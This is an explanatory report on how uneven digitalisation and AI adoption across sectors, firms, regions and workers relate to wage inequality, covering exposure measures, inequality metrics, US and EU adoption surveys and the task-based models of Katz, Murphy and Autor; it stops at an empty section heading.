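# Uneven digitalisation across sectors and its effect on inequality among workers

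## What digitalisation is and how inequality is measured

Digitalisation is the growing use of digital tools, software, data and connected machines in production and work. Examples include office payroll programs, welding robots in car plants, warehouse scanners and, since late 2022, generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Most of these technologies rely on the microprocessor, which dates from the early 1970s. Pay has become more unequal in many economies over roughly the same period. In the United States, inequality has increased sharply since 1980, while the real wages of workers without a college degree have stagnated or declined (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025, *Automation and Rent Dissipation*).

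Economists have argued for decades about how far digitalisation explains trends in inequality among workers. The question is difficult partly because digital technology reaches industries at different times and affects workers differently, and partly because people use "digitalisation", "automation" and "inequality" to mean different things.

### Automation, digitisation and platforms

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes digitisation from digitalisation in *Going Digital* (2019). It defines digitisation as the conversion of analogue data and processes into a machine-readable format, and digitalisation as the use of digital technologies and data to create new activities or change existing ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, uses "digitisation" more broadly, as one of three processes. Fernández-Macías (2018) drew up this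 scheme in *Automation, digitisation and platforms* for Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues (2025) then used it in *Work in the Digital Era* to organise more than seven years of the Centre's research.

In this scheme, automation means machines replacing human labour in some of the tasks in a production process. For example, a robot may weld car bodies while people still check the quality and adjust the line. Digitisation is the growing use of digital devices at work, especially sensors and other equipment that turn physical processes into data and data back into physical processes. Platformisation is the use of digital networks to coordinate work by algorithm, as ride-hailing apps do. Platform work has settled at 1 to 2 per cent of employment in most of Europe, but Fernández-Macías and colleagues found that the platforms'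 methods of monitoring and directing people were spreading into ordinary workplaces.

A workplace can digitise without automating anything. Eurofound's *Three vectors transforming work in the digital revolution* (2018) gives the example of psychological counselling in virtual reality, where a human psychologist and client talk through avatars and no machine takes over any part of the job. But digitised work produces a great deal of data, which makes later automation easier.

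The distinction matters for inequality because studies of robots measure only automation. In Europe, the Centre's researchers found that automation had small and often positive effects on employment, while digitisation had much larger effects on the pace of work, surveillance and workers' autonomy. A worker can keep the same job and wage but lose most of their control over the working day, a loss that wage statistics do not record.

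### Routine tasks and AI exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over individual tasks, so most research on automation starts by asking which tasks a machine can do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined these as routine tasks, which a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules, and economists used this definition for the next two decades. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much bookkeeping. Persuading a client is nonroutine, because nobody can write down the rules. "Routine" here has little to do with how dull or easy the work is. The paper's examples of nonroutine tasks include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, which most adults do without much thought. By 2018, Eurofound was already citing driverless cars and computer translation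 as examples of AI beginning to automate nonroutine tasks.

Generative AI makes the old test even less useful, since these systems draft letters and write code without anyone spelling out the steps. Researchers therefore estimate AI exposure, which is how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) set the benchmark in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the tasks in a US government database of occupations and assessed whether a language model could cut the time each one takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task had direct exposure if a chatbot alone could do this, and went into an intermediate class if someone would first have to build extra software on top of the model. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 rated the tasks.

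The number of workers counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on the weight given to intermediate tasks, which AI could speed up only with software that nobody has yet built. By convention, a directly exposed task scores 1, an intermediate task 0.5 and an unexposed task 0, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. A job with 30 per cent of its time spent on directly exposed tasks, 50 per cent on intermediate tasks and 20 per cent on unexposed tasks therefore scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55. The score would be 0.30 if intermediate tasks counted for nothing and 0.80 if they counted in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the 2023 ratings to count the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. They found 5.5 million when intermediate tasks had a weight of zero, 36.2 million at one half and 74.1 million at one. They argue that data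 cannot settle the right weight, because it reflects a choice about how much unrealised potential to treat as exposure today.

Newer ratings also change the scores of individual occupations considerably. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models re-rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs, then adjusted the scores towards the tasks people actually use Anthropic's Claude for. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

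Exposure also differs from AI use, which is the measured share of firms or workers that have adopted the technology, and from job loss. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* criticises public debate for merging these questions into a single indicator. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Measures of use also differ from one another. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a correlation below 0.4 between use recorded in chat logs and use reported by workers in surveys. A finding that "exposed" occupations have lost jobs therefore depends a good deal on which list of exposed occupations the researchers used.

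### Three ways in which the transition is uneven

Writers who call the digital transition asymmetric may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies for them differ.

Digitalisation is uneven partly because some sectors adopt technology faster than others. Fernández-Macías and colleagues report that in 2016 half of the EU's industrial robots were in the car industry, and 73 per cent were in three sectors (cars, rubber and plastics, and metal products). The speed of adoption also differs between firms, regions and countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These differences in speed can open a pay gap even when the technology benefits everyone who has it.

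Digitalisation can also be uneven in what the technology does after it is adopted. Autor and colleagues describe computers taking over the calculating and record-handling work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Computers also made comprehensive searches of the literature possible, which improved the quality of legal research and made lawyers more productive. The same technology can therefore replace some workers and help others within one firm, even when adoption does not differ between them. Economists have begun to model AI this way. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace lose pay relative to workers whose labour complements it, even though building AI employs some of the replaceable workers.

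Finally, workers differ in how easily they can move to another job. Two accounts clerks may face exactly the same software, but one who is fifty-eight and lives in a town with one big employer stands to lose more than one who is thirty and lives in a large city. *The impact of a decade of digital transformation*, by Richiardi, Westhoff and colleagues, looks at the EU between 2010 and 2019 and proposes a "conveyor belt" in which people in work pick up the skills that the digital transition demands, giving them an advantage over people out of work. If so, people who lose their jobs miss out on these skills as well as their wages. This hypothesis fits the paper's results, but the people who stayed in work may have been more adaptable to begin with.

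### Measures of inequality

The simplest common measure of pay inequality is the 90/10 ratio. It divides the wage of the worker who earns more than 90 per cent of all workers by the wage of the worker who earns more than only 10 per cent. A ratio of 5 means that the high earner makes five times as much as the low earner. Because the ratio uses only these two wages, it can stay the same while the wages between them change a great deal.

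The college premium is the percentage by which graduates' pay exceeds that of workers without a degree. If graduates average 30 dollars an hour and everyone else averages 20, the premium is 50 per cent. It compares the averages of two groups, so it leaves out pay gaps within each group. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that in the United States, inequality among college workers has risen steadily since the 1980s, while inequality among non-college workers stayed flat at first and has declined since the 1990s.

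The labour share is the part of an industry's or country's income paid to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital. A factory that adds 100 euros of value and pays 60 in wages has a labour share of 60 per cent. If robots reduce the wage bill to 50 and the remaining staff earn the same as before, the pay gaps among those staff may stay the same, but income has moved from workers to owners. OpenMind's *Inequality in the Digital Era* (2020) describes such a shift alongside growing wage inequality.

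The variance of log wages takes in every worker. Economists take the logarithm of each wage so that equal percentage differences count equally, and then compute the average squared distance from the mean. A 10 per cent rise for everybody leaves it unchanged. Its great convenience is that it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the variances within each sector + variance of the sector averages

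where larger sectors carry more weight in both terms. The same split works for regions, firms or levels of education.

Suppose an economy has two sectors with two workers each. Log wages are 2.0 and 2.4 in the first sector and 2.6 and 3.0 in the second (about 7, 11, 13 and 20 dollars an hour). The overall mean is 2.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, so the variance is their average, 0.13. Each worker is 0.2 from their sector's mean, so the within-sector part of the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The sector means are 2.2 and 2.8, each 0.3 from the overall mean, so the between-sector part is 0.3² = 0.09.

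Now the second sector adopts a technology that raises everyone's log wage there by 0.2, a wage increase of about 22 per cent. The sector means are now 2.2 and 3.0, each 0.4 from the new overall mean, so the between-sector part of the variance rises to 0.16 and total variance rises to 0.20. The gap between colleagues has not changed in either sector, so the entire increase comes from the between-sector part.

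Other changes to the same four workers move the measures in different directions. In the table, all workers in the second sector count as graduates and all workers in the first as non-graduates, and the college premium is calculated from average log wages.

| Change | Log wages | Total variance | Within sectors | Between sectors | Highest wage ÷ lowest | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
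| Starting point | 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6, 3.0 | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Second sector gains 0.2 | 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, 3.2 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 3.3 | 123% |
| Better-paid worker in first sector loses 0.2 | 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6, 3.0 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 0.123 | 2.7 | 101% |
| Lowest-paid worker loses the job | 2.4 and 2.6, 3.0 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 1.8 | 49% |

In the third row, the college premium widens, the gap within sectors narrows and the ratio of top to bottom pay does not change. This resembles what Acemoglu and Restrepo report for the United States between 1980 and 2016. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract or a licence, and economists call the excess a rent. Firms save the most by automating those jobs. Automation therefore did the most harm to workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within the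 groups it affected. Pay within those groups became more equal, but the groups fell further behind other workers.

In Brazil, digital payments spread unevenly between cities. In November 2020 the central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system that costs merchants about a tenth of what credit cards do. In *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality*, Burga, Cespedes and colleagues (2026) found that pay in small establishments rose relative to large ones, most in the cities where more people already had mobile phones, and that wage inequality within those cities fell. But the cities that adopted Pix most were also the better-paid ones. In the paper's model of the Brazilian labour market, the uneven spread of Pix lowered the variance of wages within cities but raised it between them, which cancelled part of the gain, whereas equal adoption would have lowered both. The wage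 records directly support the fall within cities, but the rise between them is a result of the simulation.

In the last row of the table, one worker in four has lost their job, yet every measure of pay inequality has improved, because people without work have no wage to count. A study that follows only the wages of people in work can therefore miss the workers a technology hurt most. Gaps in employment need their own measures, such as the difference in employment rates between graduates and non-graduates or between younger and older workers.

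### The question of cause

Any of these measures can change without any change in technology. Factory workers can lose better-paid jobs to import competition, and Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that trade raised the American college premium by 1.3 to 2.6 log points (roughly, per cent) between 1976 and 1990. When unions shrink or the minimum wage lags behind prices, pay near the bottom can fall and the 90/10 ratio can rise. The college premium depends on the supply of graduates as well as employers' demand for them. An employer with few local rivals can also pay people less than their work is worth, a form of market power that economists call monopsony. In a few European countries, the job structure polarised (grew at the top and bottom and shrank in the middle) or shifted downwards, and Fernández-Macías and colleagues link those cases more to the deregulation of labour markets than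 to technology.

The causes of inequality also overlap. A union contract that raises the wage for a task also raises the reward for automating it, so the union's loss and the automation may be a single event. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation caused about 52 per cent of the rise in American inequality between groups since 1980, but this figure depends on how their method divides such events between causes.

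A study of technology and pay is only as good as its method of controlling for these other forces. Autor and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as taking two identical economies with no outside trade and letting the price of computing collapse in only one. They instead compared industries that computerised quickly with industries that did not, and found that work shifted away from routine tasks mainly in the fast-computerising industries. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers spread, and grew in each decade after. It also appeared among men and women separately and at every level of education, which makes it hard to attribute to a better-educated workforce or to women's changing careers.

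Burga and colleagues could make a sharper comparison, between small and large establishments in the same city before and after Pix. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole city equally, but it shows only how the gap between small and large employers changed, not whether Pix also changed pay at the large ones. For that they relied on their model, in which large firms' wages also rose as small firms competed harder for staff.

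## Surveys of use: which sectors, firms, regions and workers have adopted digital tools and AI

Digital tools had spread unevenly through American jobs long before generative AI. Brookings' *Tech empowers, tech polarizes* scored occupations by the digital skill they require and examined how their jobs and pay had changed since 2002. The wage premium for digital skill nearly doubled between 2002 and 2016. In 2016, the most digital occupations paid about $73,000 a year on average and the least digital about $30,000. After 2010, jobs and wages grew fairly strongly at both ends of the scale, in fields such as computing and food preparation, and much more slowly in the middle, in fields such as office administration. The gap between cities also widened, because the share of highly digital workers grew faster in San Jose, Washington, Boston and Austin, which already had some of the highest shares,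 than elsewhere.

These scores describe occupations, so they cannot separate the reward for digital skill from the reward for the schooling that usually comes with it. They also do not show which firms bought the technology. Statistical offices have asked firms directly whether they bought AI.

### The US Census Bureau's business survey

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has used its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask American employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The survey covers about 1.2 million non-farm businesses, split into six panels. The Bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business answers at most once every twelve weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent at the start to about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

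Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no. From 17 November it asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to about 18 per cent. A government shutdown had stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so the old and new questions never ran side by side.

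The break matters for comparisons between sectors because it raised reported AI use more in some than in others. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, put the jump at 10.6 percentage points (47 per cent) in professional services and 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing. Those figures imply a rise from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording and less than three times as likely under the new one, although the gap in percentage points grew. Manufacturers were evidently using AI more in their offices than on the factory floor.

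Measured by the new question, use rose steadily from 17.3 per cent of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau then reworded the question again because an executive order had renamed the technology. Since 19 October the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) described in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The change seems to have had little effect on the results so far, as the next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

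AI use is highest in sectors where people mostly handle information. In the survey to 3 May 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector (publishing, software, telecoms) used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, around 14 per cent in retail and 19.8 per cent nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Agriculture, transport and construction are near the bottom of the ranking in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Use also varies within sectors. Health and social care is slightly above the national rate, but Kent Applied found that nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

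Use is also highest among large firms. In Willison's averages of the six surveys to 4 October 2026, the rate is 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, 27.9 per cent for those with 50 to 99 and 21.1 per cent for those with five to nine. It then rises slightly to 23.3 per cent for firms with one to four employees. Allen cites other research in which young firms, many of them very small, are active users of AI.

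Part of the size gap arises because, as Allen notes, a firm with more people and operations is more likely to meet the threshold for answering yes. Suppose every worker in the country had the same 2 per cent chance of using AI for the business, and a firm answered yes if at least one of its workers did. A firm with five workers would then answer yes with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, and a firm with 250 workers with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁰, or over 99 per cent, though AI use would be equally common among the workers of both. Real firms do not answer so mechanically, but a yes from a bank with 50,000 staff is much weaker evidence about the typical employee than a yes from a two-person design studio.

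### What firms do with AI

From November 2025 to February 2026 the Bureau added a longer set of questions, the AI supplement, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Some 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of about 10 per cent. They found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used AI, or 60 to 70 per cent weighted by employment.

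Most adopters (57 per cent) used AI in no more than three functions. They used it most often in sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI in their own tasks in 23 per cent of firms, mainly for writing and editing (85 per cent), searching for information (50 per cent) and analysing documents (47 per cent). In some firms, workers used AI even though the firm had not adopted it in any function, while in others the firm had adopted it but workers did not use it in their tasks.

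Among firms that had adopted AI, 66 per cent said that it only helped workers with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Including firms where it also replaced or created tasks, 91 per cent said that it helped with some. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

Few firms reported any effect on jobs. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 per cent said in the supplement that AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent that it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent that it had made no difference. When the Bureau asked two years earlier, the shares were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 per cent. Information was the only sector where fewer than 92 per cent reported no change.

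Firms that used AI in more functions, and firms that had invested more in reorganising around it, were more likely to report staff cuts. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once Bonney and colleagues controlled for those two factors. So the reported cuts are found where management has built AI into the business, and workers' own use of AI does not seem to put colleagues out of work. Firms with broader use also reported better commercial performance, which makes it less likely that the cuts reflect businesses in trouble. But causation could still run the other way, since a firm that already plans to cut staff has a reason to invest in AI.

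### Why estimates of use range from 18 to 78 per cent

Other surveys from about the same time give far higher rates of use.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US employers of all sizes | Firms using AI in any function | 18% (December 2025) |
| The same, weighted by employment | US employers of all sizes | Firms using AI, counted by staff | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
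| Real-Time Population Survey | US individuals | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% (November 2025) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives | Firms using AI, counted by staff | 78% (November 2025) |
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses in a payments company's records | Businesses paying for an AI product | 55.9% (September 2026) |

Allen compared the Census figures with the two other surveys and thinks the largest source of the differences is who gets counted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but about 27 per cent of employment, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9 per cent of firms and 56 per cent of employment. The Census figure therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while a household survey or a weighted average mostly reflects the workplaces where most people are employed.

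Weighting explains only part of the gap. It raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below the 78 per cent that the Atlanta Fed's executives reported. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, that some do not know the answer (about a tenth say so), and that executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 per cent of firms used AI but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

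The payments figure needs the most care because it covers only the businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. It is a good record of buying among those firms but a poor estimate for the whole economy. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, nevertheless presents it as more than half of all businesses.

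### Europe

In the EU, 20 per cent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021. National shares from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, range from 42 per cent in Denmark, 37.8 per cent in Finland and 35 per cent in Sweden down to 8.5 per cent in Bulgaria, 8.4 per cent in Poland and 5.2 per cent in Romania. The EU's 20 per cent is not directly comparable with the American 18 per cent because Eurostat leaves out finance, one of the heaviest users of AI, and firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most American firms.

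AI use in the EU varies by sector much as it does in America. In information and communication 62 per cent of businesses used AI, against 17 per cent in manufacturing, according to Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026). The gap between large and small firms is wider than in America. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) reports use at 55 per cent among firms with 250 or more employees and 17 per cent among those with 10 to 49. The gap grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38. It is also large in Germany, where AI is fairly common and the rates were 57 and 23 per cent, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026).

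Some national statistical offices have published figures for 2026. In Finland, 55 per cent of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year, and the share was 96 per cent in publishing, content production and ICT services (Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*). In Latvia, the share rose 6.3 points to 18.5 per cent, with 62.9 per cent of large firms and 15.3 per cent of small ones using AI (the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, "Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises is growing"). The gap between the two countries widened from about 26 to 36 points, but Finnish firms were roughly three times as likely as Latvian ones to use AI in both years. Latvia is falling behind by the first measure and keeping pace by the second, and the two measures often give different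 results at this early stage of adoption.

Estimates of AI use vary as much between European surveys as between American ones. A euro-area study reported in the Cyprus Mail article *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that more than 80 per cent of firms used AI in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria, compared with under 65 per cent in Italy and Ireland. Here too, larger firms and technology-heavy industries led, while construction, accommodation and transport lagged. The ranking of sectors and firm sizes is much more reliable than any single percentage.

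Some of this use affects working conditions more than pay. In a Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, 42 per cent of small and medium-sized EU firms used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps managers organise and supervise staff). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, of the firms using these tools, 36 per cent used them to monitor performance and productivity and 30 per cent to plan logistics and shifts, though most called their use limited and experimental.

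### Who is exposed

Researchers use exposure scores to identify the workers whose tasks AI could affect next, which surveys of firms do not show. Some scores, as in *GPTs are GPTs*, come from rating lists of tasks by whether AI could help with them. Others come from logs of real conversations with a chatbot. Researchers match each conversation to the closest task on the list and score each occupation by the share of its tasks that appear in the logs. If an occupation has twenty tasks and people regularly bring five of them to the chatbot, it scores 25%, even if raters think AI could help with fifteen.

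Each method has a bias. Raters judge what a model could do and tend to know little about the obstacles in a particular workplace. Logs record what people do, but they cover only one company's customers, and a question about a tax form may come from an accountant or from someone filling in their own return.

On most measures, the workers exposed to generative AI are not those whom robots displaced. Earlier automation affected routine work in factories and offices, whereas generative AI reaches further into professional jobs. Monroe (2025) reported in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* that exposure is higher among better-paid American workers, although the pattern depends on how people use AI. Clerical and administrative workers, who earn much less, are also highly exposed.

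In Brookings' digital scores, the average woman's job required slightly more digital skill than the average man's, but women were over-represented in office administration, education and health, and heavily under-represented in computing and engineering. Office administration and computing are both exposed to AI, but computing pays much more, so women's exposure is likely to be more in lower-paid clerical jobs and men's more in technical ones.

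Exposure to AI is spread fairly evenly across regions. Brookings notes that office and clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets, so people who lose them may still find other work nearby. Import competition from China, by contrast, hit some American towns very hard and barely affected others.

A high exposure score does not show what would happen to a worker who lost the job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combine exposure with the characteristics of the people in each occupation and the places where they live, and ask which groups would be more likely to adapt. This matters for inequality because well-paid exposed workers may have the savings and qualifications to move to other work. If they do, the losses could fall mainly on lower-paid exposed workers, such as clerks, even though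 exposure rises with pay.

### Who uses AI at work, and who expects to gain

Workers' reports show smaller gaps between sectors than firms' reports do. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which Allen uses, 63 per cent of workers in finance and 62 per cent in professional services used generative AI at work in November 2025. Use in manufacturing had risen by 14.5 points, or 58 per cent, in a year, which implies a level of about 40 per cent. The rate in finance was thus about one and a half times the rate in manufacturing, whereas Census figures for firms at about the same date put it at about two and a half times. Regular use is much rarer, with only 12 per cent of all workers having used generative AI every day in the previous week.

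Use of AI at work differs sharply by pay and education. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce in June 2026 for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Half of those who earned under $50,000 and had no degree never used AI at work, while 80 per cent of graduates used it at least occasionally. Fifty-four per cent of white-collar workers used it at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers.

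Workers' expectations of AI differed along the same lines. Forty-six per cent of graduates thought that AI would help them and improve their job, against 19 per cent of workers with a high-school education. Ten per cent of those earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, twice the share among high earners. Twelve per cent of Black workers expected this, against 4 per cent of white workers. Workers disagreed less about the economy as a whole. Fifty-one per cent thought that the benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6 per cent thought that most or all would go to workers.

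Groundwork Collaborative is an advocacy group with a view on economic inequality. The survey's margin of error of 2.7 points applies to the full sample, so comparisons between smaller groups are less precise. The survey also measures opinion. People who already use AI have seen what it can do in their own jobs, and some of the pessimism among low-paid workers may come from never having tried it. Their pessimism may equally come from a fair judgement of how much say they have in their employer's use of it.

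### From use to effect

Firms that use AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect pay and jobs. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among younger and more productive firms, and productive firms tend to pay more with or without AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) has the same problem. It found that labour productivity was higher where more firms had adopted AI. The paper used fixed effects, a method that removes whatever stays constant about each unit in the comparison, but not things that change at the same time as AI adoption, such as when a new management team brings in AI and reorganises the business in the same year.

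The reasons firms give for layoffs may also be unreliable. Brookings points out that a chief executive may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

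A survey can find no change in total employment even when the mix of workers has changed. For example, a firm's headcount is the same whether it hires a trainee or an experienced worker. Payroll records since 2022 show that young workers' share of jobs has fallen in occupations exposed to AI.

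## The task model: how automation lowers the relative pay of some groups

Before economists studied tasks, they explained changes in pay mostly through schooling. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the college premium rises when demand grows faster than supply. Economists call this the race between education and technology.

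### The race between education and technology

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, turned this idea into an equation that they could fit to data. They used 25 annual household surveys covering about 1.4 million American workers and sorted all labour into two kinds, graduates and high-school workers, with people who had some college counting partly as each. They assumed that relative pay follows this equation:

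log(graduate wage ÷ high-school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log(graduate labour ÷ high-school labour)]

D is employers' relative demand for graduates, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. If σ is 2 and graduates become 1 per cent cheaper relative to high-school workers, employers raise the ratio of graduates to high-school workers by 2 per cent. The higher σ is, the less a change in the relative supply of graduates affects their relative pay.

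Nobody can observe D directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew by the same amount every year. In their estimate for 1963 to 1987, a 1 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowered their relative wage by about 0.7 per cent, which implies that σ is 1.41. Rising demand pushed the relative wage up by about 3.3 per cent a year. Supply therefore had to grow by 0.033 ÷ 0.709, or roughly 4.7 per cent a year, to keep the college premium constant. Supply grew by about 4.5 per cent a year on average, but faster in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when the premium rose sharply.

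Goldin and Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007) applied the same reasoning to the years from 1890 to 2005. The spread of American high schools from about 1910 played a key role in narrowing pay gaps between 1915 and 1980. The supply of college workers grew more slowly after about 1980, which was a major reason the college premium then surged. The policy lesson was to educate more people. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) quotes President Clinton's line from the 1990s, "what you earn depends on what you learn", and describes how American high schools expanded college-preparation programmes in response to the new economy.

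One weakness in the evidence for the race is that D is whatever supply does not explain. Katz and Murphy were wary of estimating σ from 25 yearly observations that were not independent, and they showed that other values also fit the data. Demand for graduates grew fairly steadily throughout if σ is 0.5, but if σ is 4, its growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up greatly in the 1980s. The wage data alone therefore cannot show whether computers made demand for graduates grow faster. Shifts of employment between industries and occupations explained only about a third of the growth in demand. The rest happened inside sectors, and Katz and Murphy thought technology was the likely cause.

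The race between education and technology also explains less of the recent rise in inequality than of the earlier rise. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) attributes 75 per cent of the rise in American inequality between 1980 and 2000 to higher returns to education, but only 33 per cent of the rise between 2000 and 2023.

### Why falling wages are hard to explain

The race account has trouble with the level of pay as well as the gap. In the standard production function behind it, the wage of high-school workers is

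wage = (their own productivity)^((σ−1)/σ) × (total output ÷ their hours)^(1/σ)

If a new technology makes graduates more productive, output rises and nothing else in the formula changes, so high-school workers earn more too. Better-equipped engineers design more products, which creates work for the people who build and sell them. With σ at 1.41, a 10 per cent rise in output lifts high-school workers' wage by about 7 per cent. Graduates gain more, so the premium widens without anyone's pay falling.

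Real weekly wages did fall, however, for less-educated men with one to five years of work experience. In Katz and Murphy's figures, they fell between 1979 and 1987 by about 15 per cent for those who had not finished high school and about 18 per cent for those with only a high school education. College graduates with the same experience gained about 11 per cent. Less-educated workers were also becoming scarcer relative to graduates, which should have raised their relative pay.

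If technology itself lowered some workers' pay, the formula above cannot show how, because it does not include machines that take over workers' jobs. Defenders of the race model can instead attribute the lower pay to weaker unions, the minimum wage and trade, as Katz and Murphy note.

### Computers and routine tasks

Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in routine, rule-based tasks. They criticised economists who credited "skill-biased" technology for labelling the link between computers and graduates without saying what computers do. A machine need not do all of a worker's job to replace much of it. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the bank teller's job although they cannot verify a signature or make conversation.

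In their model, firms combine routine and nonroutine work:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. Computers and routine labour are perfect substitutes, so an employer will not pay more for a unit of routine work than it would cost to have a computer do it. As computing gets cheaper, pay per unit of routine work falls. Pay for nonroutine work rises, because each nonroutine worker has more routine work to build on. With β at one half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work. Some workers switch to nonroutine work, and the people with little talent for it lose the most.

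For simplicity, Autor and colleagues made the extreme assumption that computers are perfect substitutes for labour in routine tasks. They needed only that computers replace routine work more easily than nonroutine work. They also expected computers to do little to replace or assist workers in nonroutine manual jobs such as cleaning and truck driving. If routine jobs tend to be in the middle of the pay scale, computers could therefore cause job polarisation, which a model with only graduates and non-graduates cannot produce.

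To test the task model, Autor and colleagues scored jobs by their tasks, setting the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. Routine clerical and information work fell from about 53 in 1980 to 44 in 1998, while nonroutine analytic work rose from 50 in 1960 to 59 in 1998. They calculated that changes in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that came from changes within the same occupations.

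### Tasks, comparative advantage and task shares

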